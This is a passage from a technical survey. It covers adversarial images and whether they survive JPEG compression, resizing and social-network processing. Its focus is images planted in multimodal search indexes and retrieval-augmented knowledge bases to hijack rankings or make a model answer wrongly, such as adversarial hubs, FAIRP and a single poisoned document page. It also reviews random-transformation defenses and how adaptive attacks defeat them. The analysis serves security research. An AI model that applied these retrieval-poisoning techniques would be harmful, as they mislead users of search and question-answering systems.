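|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for JPEG | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.0665 |
| One fixed quality | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.0684 |
| With the quality search | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.1210 |

The fixed-quality attack lost about four fifths of its success when the guessed JPEG quality was off by 10. At quality 90, it did worse than the attack that ignored JPEG compression, so adapting to the wrong quality can be worse than not adapting.

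The method in the bottom row queries the target system once for each image and then searches for the quality to optimise for. Because the attacker is finding out the setting, the result doesn't show that a single image can survive all three qualities. Someone who alters a query photo could use this method, but someone who plants an image could not. It also produced 77% more distortion than the fixed-quality attack.

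*Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) found the same dependence in a more extreme form. It approximated JPEG by deleting high frequencies and optimised images through that approximation. The images stopped working as attacks when the defender didn't apply JPEG. Shin and Song's perturbations for quality 25 had failed in much the same way on uncompressed images.

When the attacker knows the JPEG quality setting, the choice of setting gives little protection. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested attacks that sent gradients through JPEG at a range of qualities. With a budget of 8/255, the most protective setting left a ResNet-50 classifier with about 20% accuracy, and none gave a vision transformer (the network type used in ViT-B/32) much protection. So for a single JPEG step, robustness depends a good deal on whether the attacker can find out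 the quality setting.

Without that number, an attacker can optimise over a wide range of settings, as Zou and colleagues did for their camouflaged images, and accept some loss at each. The alternative is to measure what a particular platform does.

### Learning the processing from before-and-after pairs

An attacker can upload images to a social network and download the processed copies. With enough pairs of originals and copies, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate the platform's processing. This network is differentiable even if the platform's software isn't, so the attacker can put it in front of the target model and optimise the adversarial image through both.

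*Towards compression-resistant privacy-preserving photo sharing on social networks* (2020) introduced this method as ComReAdv. The perturbations were meant to stop others from analysing people's photos. An encoder-decoder network called ComModel learns the platform's compression from pairs of original and compressed images, and existing attack methods then include this network when optimising the perturbation. ComModel makes no assumption about the compression method, so it could in principle handle WebP or AVIF.

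Liu, Zhou and colleagues took the idea further in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, noting that Facebook does more than compress images. Earlier studies had compared images before upload and after download. They found that Facebook decodes the image, clips values outside the valid range, resizes images above 2,048 pixels, applies an enhancement filter, and then saves a JPEG. Nobody outside Facebook has fully worked out how the filter adapts to each image. The JPEG quality also varies with the image, by a rule that Liu and colleagues call "mysterious".

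The JPEG quality is easy to read, because every JPEG file contains its quantization table. Liu and colleagues uploaded perturbed images made from 3,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the tables in the downloaded files with the standard one. Facebook had used quality 92 for most of them. Using the same method, they settled on 58 for WeChat and 85 for QQ, two Chinese messaging services. An attacker can therefore find a platform's usual quality with a few uploads. But the table reveals only the last compression, and a crawler or search index doesn't return its copy for inspection.

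Their simulator has two parts. The first is a U-Net, a network that condenses an image through four stages and then rebuilds it through four more. Liu and colleagues add its output to the original image, so the U-Net has to learn only the changes that the platform makes and not the picture. The second part is Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG at the measured quality. Training adjusts the U-Net's parameters θ to minimise

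$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big\|\,\mathrm{OSN}(x_i)-\hat J\big(x_i+\Omega_\theta(x_i),\,q\big)\Big\|_2$$

where OSN(x) is the platform's copy of image x, Ω is the U-Net, Ĵ is the differentiable JPEG and q is the quality. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 pairs improved the simulator considerably, while 5,000 brought almost no further gain. Three thousand uploads is a manageable amount of work. Liu and colleagues also published their code and more than 10,000 pairs, so another attacker may not need to upload anything, provided the platforms haven't changed their processing since.

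The attack then has to fool the classifier both with and without the upload. With G for the simulator, y for the correct label and CE for the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability, the perturbed image x* maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(x^*,y)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(G(x^*),y)$$

This is expectation over transformation with two cases, upload and no upload, weighted by λ. At λ = 1 it becomes an ordinary non-adaptive attack. A smaller λ generally makes the adversarial image more effective after upload but less effective without it, and Liu and colleagues recommend a relatively small value. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, they apply the same weighting to the classifier's margins and add a term that keeps the perturbation small.

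### Results on Facebook, WeChat and QQ

Liu and colleagues uploaded the finished images to the real platforms and classified the copies that came back. They used 200 test images for Facebook, 100 for WeChat and 50 for QQ, because the platforms limit uploads.

Before upload to Facebook, the plain Carlini-Wagner attack and the adapted version both worked on 100% of images. After upload, the plain attack worked on 12% to 27.5% of images, depending on which of four classifiers it targeted, and the adapted version worked on 63.5% to 88%. Because every image worked before upload, these success rates are also survival rates.

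The plain attack was an easy one for the platform to destroy. It has a setting for how far past the classifier's decision boundary an image should go, and Liu and colleagues left it at zero. Its images may therefore have been only just on the wrong side, where almost any disturbance could push them back, as Liu and colleagues themselves suggest. Even without adaptation, a version of PGD with momentum did better than this attack on all three platforms, while ordinary PGD did better only on Facebook. For one classifier, VGG-19, the success rates after uploading were:

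| Attack | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, plain | 12.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted | 70.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| PGD, plain | 45.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| PGD, adapted | 93.0% | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| PGD with momentum, plain | 77.5% | 34.0% | 24.0% |
| PGD with momentum, adapted | 94.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

Adaptation helped in every row and on every platform, although the QQ figures are rough. A rate of 60% is 30 images out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. That is precise enough to conclude that adapted PGD beat plain PGD, which worked on four images, but not that QQ is harsher than WeChat.

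The perturbation sizes also differ between columns. The budget for both versions of PGD was 1/255 on Facebook, 2/255 on QQ and 3/255 on WeChat. The adapted Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average length of 0.60 on Facebook, 2.23 on QQ and 2.94 on WeChat, so those on WeChat were nearly five times as large as those on Facebook but had a slightly lower success rate. All of these perturbations are still faint compared with the 8/255 or 16/255 that attacks on embeddings commonly use.

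The attacker had other advantages, including full access to the classifier. Any wrong label counted as a success, even one caused only by the platform degrading the picture. The attacked models were all classifiers, whereas a planted image needs an attack that aims for a specific output, the kind that Kurakin and colleagues found easiest to destroy.

It isn't clear how much the learned part of the simulator contributes to the attack's success. Against a ResNet-50 classifier on Facebook, plain PGD kept a success rate of 43.5%. Using the U-Net and its shortcut without the JPEG layer raised this to 60.5%, and adding the JPEG layer raised it to 88.5%. Shin and Song's method, which has a JPEG approximation but no learned part, reached 81.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing that the platform uses JPEG. An attacker with only a learned imitation of an unfamiliar format might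 end up closer to 60.5%.

The joint loss has a clearer advantage on unprocessed images. Shin and Song's method, combined with the Carlini-Wagner attack on VGG-19, succeeded on 65% of images after Facebook processed them but only 14.5% before. The joint version succeeded on 70% after processing and 100% before.

ComModel did poorly in the same tests. Liu and colleagues retrained it on their own pairs and used it with PGD against VGG-19. The success rate after upload to Facebook was 64.5%, compared with 89.5% for Shin and Song's method. A competing team ran this retest, but it used ComModel's public training settings.

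ComModel had nevertheless imitated Facebook's output more accurately than the JPEG approximation, with a mean squared error of 8.31 against 9.94. Liu and colleagues write that a better simulation generally leads to more durable attacks, but in this comparison the more accurate simulation led to less durable ones. The attack depends on the network's gradients, which can be misleading even when its pixel values are close to correct on average.

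The simulator also can't have learned much about resizing. Its training images were 256 by 256 pixels, far below the size at which Facebook starts to shrink them, so the Facebook results mainly reflect an enhancement filter and mild JPEG compression. Facebook wouldn't shrink the seller's 1600 by 1200 pixel photo either, but many platforms and crawlers would reduce it to a thumbnail.

### The wrong platform and a second step

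An attacker may not know which platform the image will pass through. Liu and colleagues therefore took perturbations that they had optimised for Facebook and sent them through the other two services:

| Attack on VGG-19 | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, plain | 12.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted to Facebook | 70.0% | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| PGD, plain | 45.0% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
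| PGD, adapted to Facebook | 93.0% | 25.0% | 26.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the method still generalises to other platforms. This is fair for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which kept more than half of its success, but generous for PGD, because adapting to Facebook added only about five percentage points on WeChat and QQ.

Part of the drop may be due to the small perturbations rather than the wrong simulator. The images adapted to Facebook had a budget of 1/255 everywhere, while those adapted to WeChat had 3/255. A bigger budget probably isn't enough by itself, since plain PGD did about equally well on WeChat with 1/255 (19.5%) and with 3/255 (20.0%). Nobody sent images adapted to Facebook through WeChat at the larger budget, which would settle the question.

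A planted image normally goes through several processing steps run by different operators, and Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring that. Their attacker planned only for Facebook's processing, but they applied one more operation to the copies Facebook returned before classifying them. They intended these operations as defenses, but two, JPEG compression at quality 75 and a random resize with padding, resemble ordinary ingestion.

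| Attack on ResNet-50 | After Facebook | Then JPEG at quality 75 | Then resize and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, plain | 19.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted | 70.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% |
| PGD, plain | 43.5% | 19.5% | 23.5% |
| PGD, adapted | 88.5% | 39.5% | 41.5% |
| PGD with momentum, plain | 67.0% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| PGD with momentum, adapted | 88.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |

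The adapted attacks still succeeded more often than the plain ones after the second step, but that step greatly reduced their success. JPEG at quality 75 cut the success of both adapted and plain PGD to 45% of its earlier level. The adapted Carlini-Wagner attack lost a larger share of its success than the plain one. Adapting to Facebook made these two attacks more successful before the second step, but no more robust to a step they weren't adapted to.

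Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes on degraded pictures. One of the other second steps, which was supposed to remove perturbations, raised the plain Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate from 19.0% to 34.5%. The true effect of the perturbation after two steps could be smaller than it appears in the table.

The attacker could have done better by including the second step in the optimisation, and a real pipeline might well include a step they could guess, such as the default settings of *img2dataset* followed by CLIP's preprocessing. Liu and colleagues tested neither case. They tested one real platform and one simulated step, and did not follow an image through a platform, a crawler's resize and an encoder's crop with each setting hidden from the attacker. The success rate of an adapted attack through such a chain is unknown.

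More recent work on social networks has mostly turned to protecting faces. The 2024 paper *DF-RAP* covers perturbations that defend photos against deepfakes on real social networks. Security Boulevard's *GAP-Diff* (2025) describes a method, presented at that year's NDSS security conference, that adds protective noise to photos so that others can't train an image generator on someone's face. Because social networks' JPEG compression easily erases the noise of earlier methods, this one trains its noise generator to withstand JPEG and other likely processing. Like MetaCloak-JPEG, these systems succeed if they spoil a generator's output in any way, while a planted image has to reach a particular place in an index.

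## How much does a retrieval attack lose in processing?

An attack on a classifier works once a wrong label scores higher than the right one, and the list of labels is fixed. A planted image in a search index is instead ranked against every other image in the gallery, so the score it has to beat varies by query and can rise when the operator adds pictures. The planted image can lose some similarity to the query in processing and still rank if it started far enough ahead of the other images.

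### The margin over rival images

Let f be the encoder, x′ the planted image, t the processing, q the embedding of a query, and s_k(q) the similarity of the kth-best genuine image. The planted image's margin is

$$m_k(q)=\cos\big(f(t(x')),\,q\big)-s_k(q)$$

The planted image appears among the first k results when this margin is above zero, so the hit rate at k is the share of queries with a positive margin. Genuine images go through the same processing, but their embeddings usually move much less, so most of the loss comes from changes to the planted image's embedding.

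Zhang and colleagues call their planted image an adversarial hub because its embedding lies close to those of many unrelated queries. In ImageBind, the hub's average similarity is 0.392, against 0.311 for genuine images. That lead is 0.081, so processing that reduced the hub's similarity by about a fifth would remove it.

The usable margin is smaller than that, because the hub also has to outscore any wrong image that scores higher than the correct one. In the clean gallery of 5,000 images, ImageBind ranked the correct image first for only about half of the captions, so the rest had at least one such wrong image.

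Margins also vary between queries. The hub ranked first for 85.1% of the captions, so on the other 15% it was behind a rival before any processing. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve centered on 0.08, with enough spread to put 85% of them above zero. If processing then lowered the hub's similarity to every caption by the same amount, the effect would be:

| Similarity lost | Captions for which the hub still ranks first |
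|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 0.04 | 70% |
| 0.08 | 50% |
| 0.12 | 30% |
| 0.16 | 15% |

The bell curve is an assumption, and the real margins may be lopsided. But any spread in the margins makes the hit rate fall gradually, so a hub that has lost its whole average advantage can still rank first for many queries. Even a hit rate of 15% would put it first for 3,750 of the 25,000 captions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how the hub's rank depends on the perturbation budget:

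| Budget | Ranks first | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8% | 96.4% |
| 16/255 | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| 32/255 | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| 64/255 | 91.5% | 99.5% |

Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the hub's rate of ranking first by 22 percentage points, but its rate of ranking in the top ten by less than three. Processing that halved the strength of a finished perturbation would probably reduce the hub's success more, because the attacker in this test optimised a new perturbation for the smaller budget.

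At the bottom of the table, quadrupling the budget from 16/255 to 64/255 raised the first-place result by only six points. A hub has to be close to many different captions, so its best position is near their average, and larger pixel changes can't bring it close to all of them. A larger budget therefore doesn't give the attacker a much bigger margin to lose in processing.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues aimed hubs at captions from other collections and tested them on the usual captions, so the hubs were slightly off target. Hubs aimed at video captions ranked first for 35.8% of queries and in the first ten for 76.8%. Hubs aimed at descriptions of sounds ranked first for 10.6% and in the first ten for 41.9%. These images went through no processing, but processing also moves an embedding away from its target. If the effect is similar, an attack will lose first place long before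 it drops out of the first ten, and counting only first places will show a larger loss than counting the first ten.

### Narrow targets and weak rivals

An attacker who targets a single query can get much closer to it. In the *Adversarial Illusions* experiment described earlier, the plain attack on ImageBind reached a similarity of 0.77 to its target. This was 0.48 above the average for genuine pictures, a lead about six times the hub's. One JPEG step lowered the similarity by 0.60, so even that lead was too small for an attack not adapted to compression.

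A hub's rank depends on the images it competes with as well as on its target. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for five concepts, including Spotify and LeBron James, after checking that none of the concepts appeared in the test collection's captions. They aimed each hub at ten captions about its concept and tested it on ten others. Each hub ranked first for all ten of its test captions.

That perfect score is partly due to weak competition. A gallery with no pictures of LeBron James probably has nothing that closely matches a query about him, so a hub could lose a good deal of similarity to the query and still rank first. A seller who wants a product photo to rank for a rival brand's name faces stronger competition, because the index is likely to contain many of the brand's own photos.

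An attack can lose less rank in processing before it fails when the queries are images rather than text. In a gallery with one photo from each of 200 bird species, the hub typically ranked about fourth when the queries were other bird photos. It already missed first place, but it could drop a few places and stay in the top ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that embeddings of a single kind of input may be more compact, which would give an attacker less space to exploit.

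### A hub optimised with transformations

Zhang and colleagues also included standard image transformations when optimising a hub. On ImageBind, this hub ranked first for 24.6% of queries, compared with 85.1% for the plain hub with no defense in place. They report the result in one sentence, without giving the strengths of the transformations or stating outright whether the finished hub went through them before the search.

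The finished hub probably went through the transformations. The same transformations reduced correct first-place results in the clean gallery by 14.1% on average, which could happen only if the experimenters applied them to the searched images or to the queries. If the finished hub had skipped them, the 24.6% would measure the loss from adaptation on an unprocessed image, not whether the attack survives processing.

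On the likelier reading, the adapted hub's success rate with the transformations was 29% of the plain hub's rate without them. This figure compares two different hubs, so it isn't a survival rate. It is still much worse than the 88% success of the adapted attack in *Adversarial Illusions*, which had to match one label after JPEG. The hub's small margin could explain much of the difference, although the processing also differed.

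Whether 24.6% is enough depends on the attacker's aim. At that rate, an adversarial image still ranks first for about 6,150 of 25,000 captions, some sixty times as many as the ordinary image that ranks first most often. That would satisfy a spammer who wants to appear in as many searches as possible. An attacker who needs to rank first for one particular query would have about a one in four chance, unless they optimised the image for that query instead.

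The drop in clean retrieval also suggests that these transformations were harsher than ordinary ingestion, since JPEG at quality 75 barely changes clean ImageBind embeddings. An adapted hub might do better after a typical web pipeline. Zhang and colleagues write that adaptive attacks can circumvent defenses such as JPEG compression, citing the work on classifiers. For hubs, their own figure supports only the weaker claim that the attack still worked but lost most of its reach.

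### Random resizing for a universal perturbation

The clearest evidence that adapting to resizing helps retrieval attacks comes from an attack on queries. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* computes a single pattern that an attacker can add to any query photo to make the search return irrelevant results. This is easier than planting an image, because the pattern only has to push the query away from its true matches, in any direction.

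The experimenters tested the pattern on photos of Oxford and Paris landmarks, using three neural networks and two ways of condensing each network's output into an embedding. They measured damage by the dropping rate. With M for a measure of retrieval quality, such as the share of relevant images among the first ten results, this is

$$\text{dropping rate}=\frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{attacked}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

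averaged over several measures and datasets. It gives the proportion of retrieval quality lost, so it is neither a success rate nor a survival rate.

Results from classifiers don't always apply to search, apparently because a query can change class and still be close to many of its old neighbors. In the study, the experimenters sorted photos into clusters, treated each cluster as a class, and trained one perturbation to change a photo's class. They trained another to reverse the order of the search results, with more weight on the top of the list. On ResNet-101 with one of the two condensing methods, the class-based perturbation removed 23.8% of retrieval quality and the ranking-based one removed 68.5%. On VGG-16, the figures were much closer, at 57.6% and 63.7%.

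Networks of this kind accept photos of any size, so the attacker may not know the size at which the system will encode the query. To account for this, the experimenters resize a training photo to a random width and height in each round, keeping its proportions roughly the same. They stretch or shrink the perturbation to fit, add it to the photo, and use the gradient to update the perturbation. This is expectation over transformation with one draw per round and resizing as the only transformation.

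| Sizes used in training, in pixels | Dropping rate, AlexNet | Dropping rate, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 362 only | 16.9% | 25.9% |
| 1024 only | 24.7% | 30.4% |
| 768 to 1024 | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| 512 to 1024 | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| 256 to 1024 | 56.9% | 63.7% |
| 128 to 1024 | 53.2% | 61.9% |

With AlexNet, the search kept 83% of its clean quality against the perturbation trained at 362 pixels, but only 43% against the one trained on sizes from 256 to 1024. Guessing too wide a range also hurts the attack less than guessing too narrow a range. Extending the best range down to 128 pixels weakened the attack by under four points, while starting the range at 768 weakened it by almost 18. An attacker who can't find out the operator's settings is therefore better off including sizes that may never occur.

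The experiment doesn't closely match what happens to an image planted in a web pipeline. The experimenters resized the perturbation before adding it to a photo, rather than resizing the finished adversarial image. With ordinary interpolation, the order makes little difference apart from rounding and clipping. However, these benchmark tests didn't include a JPEG step. The table also doesn't separate results by the size of the test photo, so it can't show the loss from a particular size mismatch.

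The attack's goal matters even more. If resizing shifts a perturbed query's embedding, the embedding may still be far from its true matches, in which case the attack still succeeds. A planted image whose embedding shifted in the same way would no longer match its query. Random resizing should help with planted images too, for the reasons the two-crawler example illustrated, but the gain may be smaller.

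### How FAIRP builds in a margin

*FAIRP*, from November 2026, provides the most direct test of planted images after processing. The target system answers questions about a photo by fetching records from a knowledge base of 481,782 records, each containing an image and a text. The attacker submits three images unrelated to the question, and the knowledge base generates its own caption for each. The attack succeeds if these records displace useful evidence and the model then gives a wrong answer, which the attacker doesn't choose.

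In the main setting, the system adds the image and text embeddings together, for queries and records alike. The attacker controls only the image half of a record. An honest caption for an unrelated picture pulls the record away from the query, so the image has to overshoot. With b for the best score that any record in the clean knowledge base achieves, the retrieval part of the optimisation minimises

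$$\max\big(0,\ b+\kappa-\cos(q,\,f(x'))\big)$$

FAIRP sets κ to 0.3, so the optimisation keeps pushing until the image alone beats the best genuine record by 0.3.

Suppose the best genuine record scores 0.60 and the attacker's image reaches 0.90. Its caption has a similarity of 0.20 to the query and 0.20 to the image. If all these embeddings have length one, the whole record scores

$$\frac{0.90+0.20}{\sqrt{2+2\times 0.20}}\approx 0.71$$

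Before processing, the image's similarity to the query is 0.90 and the record wins by 0.11. If processing lowers that similarity to 0.80, the record's score falls to 0.65 and it still wins. At 0.70, the score falls to 0.58 and the record loses. Without the extra 0.3, the image would start at 0.60 and the record at 0.52, so the attack would fail even before processing. FAIRP added this margin to make up for the caption, but any margin left after that can also offset losses from compression.

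FAIRP's way of keeping the perturbation faint probably helps too. It penalises visible differences from the original and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, rather than setting a fixed budget for each pixel value. The second penalty favours smooth patterns, which compression and blur preserve better than fine ones. The finished images averaged 31.08 decibels against their originals, equivalent to a typical change of about 7 levels out of 255, which is close to that of an attack using a full budget of 8/255. The attack is non-adaptive because its optimisation includes no compression or resizing, but it shares some features with an adaptive one.

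### FAIRP after compression, blur, cropping and resizing

Of the 100 queries on which the attack had already worked, these numbers survived each kind of processing:

| Processing | Planted image still in the first three | Attack still works |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 85 | 98 | 93 |
| Slight blur | 97 | 95 |
| Trimming 3% and restoring the size | 98 | 96 |
| Shrinking to 90% and restoring the size | 79 | 74 |

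These survival rates are more trustworthy than most because FAIRP included controls. It also submitted the source images unchanged, with weak random noise, and with strong random noise. None of these reached the first three results for any of 1,000 queries, so the planted images ranked because of the optimised perturbation.

With 100 cases, the differences between JPEG, blur and cropping could easily be due to chance. The attack clearly survives resizing less often, though its true survival rate there could be between about 65% and 82%.

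Shrinking images to 90% broke 26 attacks, while blurring them broke five, even though shrinking should discard much less fine detail. The blur had a standard deviation of 0.75 pixels, which halves the strength of a pattern that repeats every four pixels and removes most of the finest detail. Loss of fine detail therefore doesn't explain the result for resizing. The resize method may have sampled the pixels unevenly. FAIRP doesn't name the method, so an operator who uses area averaging can't assume the same loss.

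In all four tests, nearly every query that still retrieved a planted image also produced a wrong answer. After resizing, for example, 74 of 79 such queries did. This is surprising given a separate test that used the SigLIP encoder and retrieval by image alone. In that test, one planted image always reached the first three results, which left two places for genuine evidence, and the attack worked on only 22.8% of eligible queries. With three planted images, it worked on 95.2%.

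If resizing had removed two of the three images for most queries, the number of wrong answers should have dropped much further below the number of retrievals. It seems more likely that the images for a given query tended to survive or fail together. The margin argument predicts this, because all three images target the same query and compete with the same rivals.

FAIRP doesn't report which of its three retrieval encoders produced the 100 successes, and attacks on some encoders may survive processing better than others. In another test, FAIRP reworded the questions instead of altering the planted images. Judged the same way, 90.6% of successful attacks survived the rewording with UniIR (a version of CLIP adapted for retrieval), 82.7% with standard CLIP and 74.2% with SigLIP. Attacks on UniIR evidently had more margin, so if most of the 100 cases came from UniIR, the figures for processing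 would be too optimistic for the other two.

Multiplying these rates by the initial success rate gives an estimate of how often a new attack would survive. FAIRP measures the initial rate only on eligible queries, which the model answered wrongly without retrieval and correctly with clean retrieval. Attacks aimed at a single query succeeded on 77.6% of these on average. If the 100 cases were typical, that would fall to about 72% after JPEG and 57% after resizing. Eligible queries are a minority. In one combination of encoder and answering model, 262 of 1,000 queries were eligible and the attack worked on 225 of them, or 22.5% of all queries.

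### From single steps to a whole pipeline

All four of FAIRP's processing steps were mild. Shrinking an image to 90% and enlarging it again disturbs it much less than the crawler's resizing, which leaves the seller's photo at 16% of its original width. Quality 85 matches the setting Liu and colleagues found on QQ, but WeChat compressed images much more heavily.

The experimenters also applied each step alone. Multiplying the survival rates for JPEG and resizing gives an estimate of 69% for survival after both. Survival could stay near 74% if both steps break the same fragile attacks, but losses of similarity can also accumulate. In the example where the record led by 0.11, a step that lowered the image's similarity by 0.10 left the record ahead and would look harmless when tested alone, but a second such step would put the record behind.

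The attacker in these tests had white-box access to the image encoder and the captioning model. Access to the encoder matters because FAIRP's images rarely ranked when the system used a different one. The tests therefore show how an attack fares when the attacker has full knowledge of the encoder but does not account for processing. An attack adapted to the processing might survive better, and the simplest change would be to raise κ, but nobody has reported how much visible distortion that would require.

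Other ingestion steps can weaken an attack more than compression does. The experimenters adapted some earlier attacks that relied on attacker-written text, letting the knowledge base replace that text with its own captions. These attacks then succeeded on an average of 2.3% of eligible queries. Some of the images still ranked, but their new captions were accurate and therefore not misleading. Others had been optimised together with the attacker's text and dropped out of the top three results without it.

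Some search methods also reduce the attack's margin. FAIRP's average success was 89.8% when the search compared images alone and 77.6% when it gave image and text equal weight. It fell to 60.1% when the system searched with four wordings of the question and merged the results. An image that survives compression in an image-only index could fail in one that also uses captions, because it would start with a smaller margin.

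### One planted page in a document index

Some systems search screenshots of document pages instead of photographs. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attack such systems with a single page image. They perturb it within 8/255 over 250 steps to make the search return the page and the model give the attacker's answer. In the targeted version, they raise the page's similarity to the chosen queries and lower its similarity to all others.

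By default, the system passes only the first-ranked page to the model, so the attack needs a positive margin at k = 1, whereas FAIRP's images only had to rank in the top three. Judging by the hub results, a small loss of similarity hurts an attack most when it has to rank first. Processing could also leave the page in first place but damage the part of the perturbation that controls the answer.

Shereen and colleagues describe three defenses in their experimental design. One retrieves five pages instead of one, another asks a model to judge whether the pages and the answer are relevant, and the third rewords the query. None of them changes the planted page's pixels. Retrieving five pages makes retrieval easier for the attacker, because the planted page only has to beat the fifth-best genuine page. However, it then competes with four other pages for influence over the answer.

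A document pipeline could disturb the pixels even if it wasn't designed as a defense. If the attacker submits a PDF and the operator's software takes the screenshot, the software resamples any image on the page to fit its own resolution. The attacker would need to know or guess that resolution, much as the seller has to guess the crawler's thumbnail size.

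## Could an index operator choose processing that stops adaptive attacks?

An adaptive attacker optimises an image for the processing they expect. An index operator controls the last steps before the encoder, so they could respond by resizing and cropping at random there, or by passing every image through a neural network that redraws it. Researchers have tested both on classifiers. Both make attacks harder, but at the budgets common in attacks on search, neither has stopped most attacks by someone who knows the method and has enough computing time.

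### Random resizing and cropping

Two defenses published in 2018 made random processing popular. Guo, Rana and colleagues randomly cropped and rescaled images, among other treatments. Xie and colleagues resized each image by a random amount, then padded it. Xie's defense came second in a 2017 NeurIPS contest. However, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) that its evaluation left out attackers who knew the transformations.

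Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then attacked both defenses with expectation over transformation (EOT) and succeeded every time. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, checked whether the attacker had needed EOT at all. They repeated the attacks with one random draw per round instead of 30:

| Defense | Gradients computed, with EOT | Success | Gradients computed, one draw per round | Success |
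|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

The simpler attack works because the random draws average out over PGD's many small steps. Even rotating each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction didn't help the defender. At 8/255, the attack succeeded every time, both with 50 steps and one draw per step and with ten steps and five draws per step.

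EOT helped only when there was far more randomness. Gao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range, or about 128 levels. Targeted attacks then succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per round, compared with 34.8% with one draw and the same total number of gradients. Noise that strong would ruin most pictures for an ordinary encoder.

Later defenses combined many kinds of transformation, such as Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random selection in random order. Its designers had tested it with an attack that got its gradients from small networks trained to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it at 16/255 on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The attack lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 52.3% with the imitation networks, and to 25.2% with exact gradients wherever a transformation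 had them. The imitation networks did worse partly because each could move image content by only about 11 pixels, too little to reproduce a crop.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tuned the strongest random defense they could find. It classified 89.0% of clean images correctly and 70.8% under a standard EOT attack, but only 6.3% after they improved the attack's loss function and optimizer. An operator who tested this defense only with standard EOT would have badly overestimated its robustness.

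### Training the model to ignore the randomness

Random processing also confuses a model about honest images, so defenders usually train the model on processed pictures until it ignores the transformations. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If F is the classifier and t any of the random transformations, a perfectly trained model would satisfy

$$F(t(x)) = F(x)$$

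for every image x, including adversarial ones. Processing would then make no difference to the answer, and the attacker could ignore it.

They illustrate this with "images" that are single numbers. One class averages +1 and the other −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defense adds a random number that averages 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move each image by 0.5, their formulas give:

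| | Right without an attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many shifts | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defense seems to help a little until retraining and voting cancel the gain. The middle column shows that, in this example, the random shift never leaves more images correctly classified under attack than having no defense. The shift only removes some vulnerable images from the last column's denominator.

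The same thing happened with real pictures from Imagenette. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, retraining a classifier on images processed with up to six of BaRT's transformations raised its clean accuracy above 90% but raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Search encoders differ slightly because small transformations barely change their output for ordinary images but do change it for adversarial ones, as the *GapAttack* experiment showed. Random processing can therefore stop attackers who didn't plan for it, but so can a fixed JPEG step. The adapted attacks on ImageBind were also not much less stable than clean images.

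### Keeping the settings secret

An index operator can encode each image once, with secret random settings, and someone who plants an image gets no immediate feedback. These experiments mostly leave out this advantage. Gao and colleagues accept that random processing makes attacks harder when the attacker knows little about it and can send few queries. They add that an attacker may still work out the transformations from a system's answers, unless the operator keeps changing the transformations. A service that applies the same processing to query photos could reveal its settings this way.

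Hiding only the strength of the processing may not achieve much. Sui, Li and colleagues tested this in *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), using learned compression, in which one neural network turns an image into a short code and another rebuilds the picture. They used six quality levels and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. A 4/255 perturbation made for the lowest quality level left the classifier 87.2% accurate at the highest.

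The attackers then trained their own copies of the compression network, with settings chosen independently of the target's, and optimised their attack for two well-chosen levels at once. This lowered average accuracy across the target's six levels to 46.8%, and accuracy did not exceed 54.5% at any level.

A single random draw per image also rewards persistence. If a planted image has a 10% chance of surviving, an attacker who uploads ten different versions has about a 65% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the draws are independent. The operator could remove this element of luck by encoding many random copies and storing their average embedding ē. For embeddings e₁ to eₙ of length one and a target c, the similarity would be

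$$\cos(\bar e, c)=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(e_i,c)}{\|\bar e\|}$$

The numerator is what EOT maximises, so the operator would be storing the quantity the attacker optimised. The length of ē is at most one, so dividing by it never lowers a positive similarity. The division raises the similarity more when the embeddings of an image's random copies are more scattered, and many adversarial images have more scattered embeddings than honest ones.

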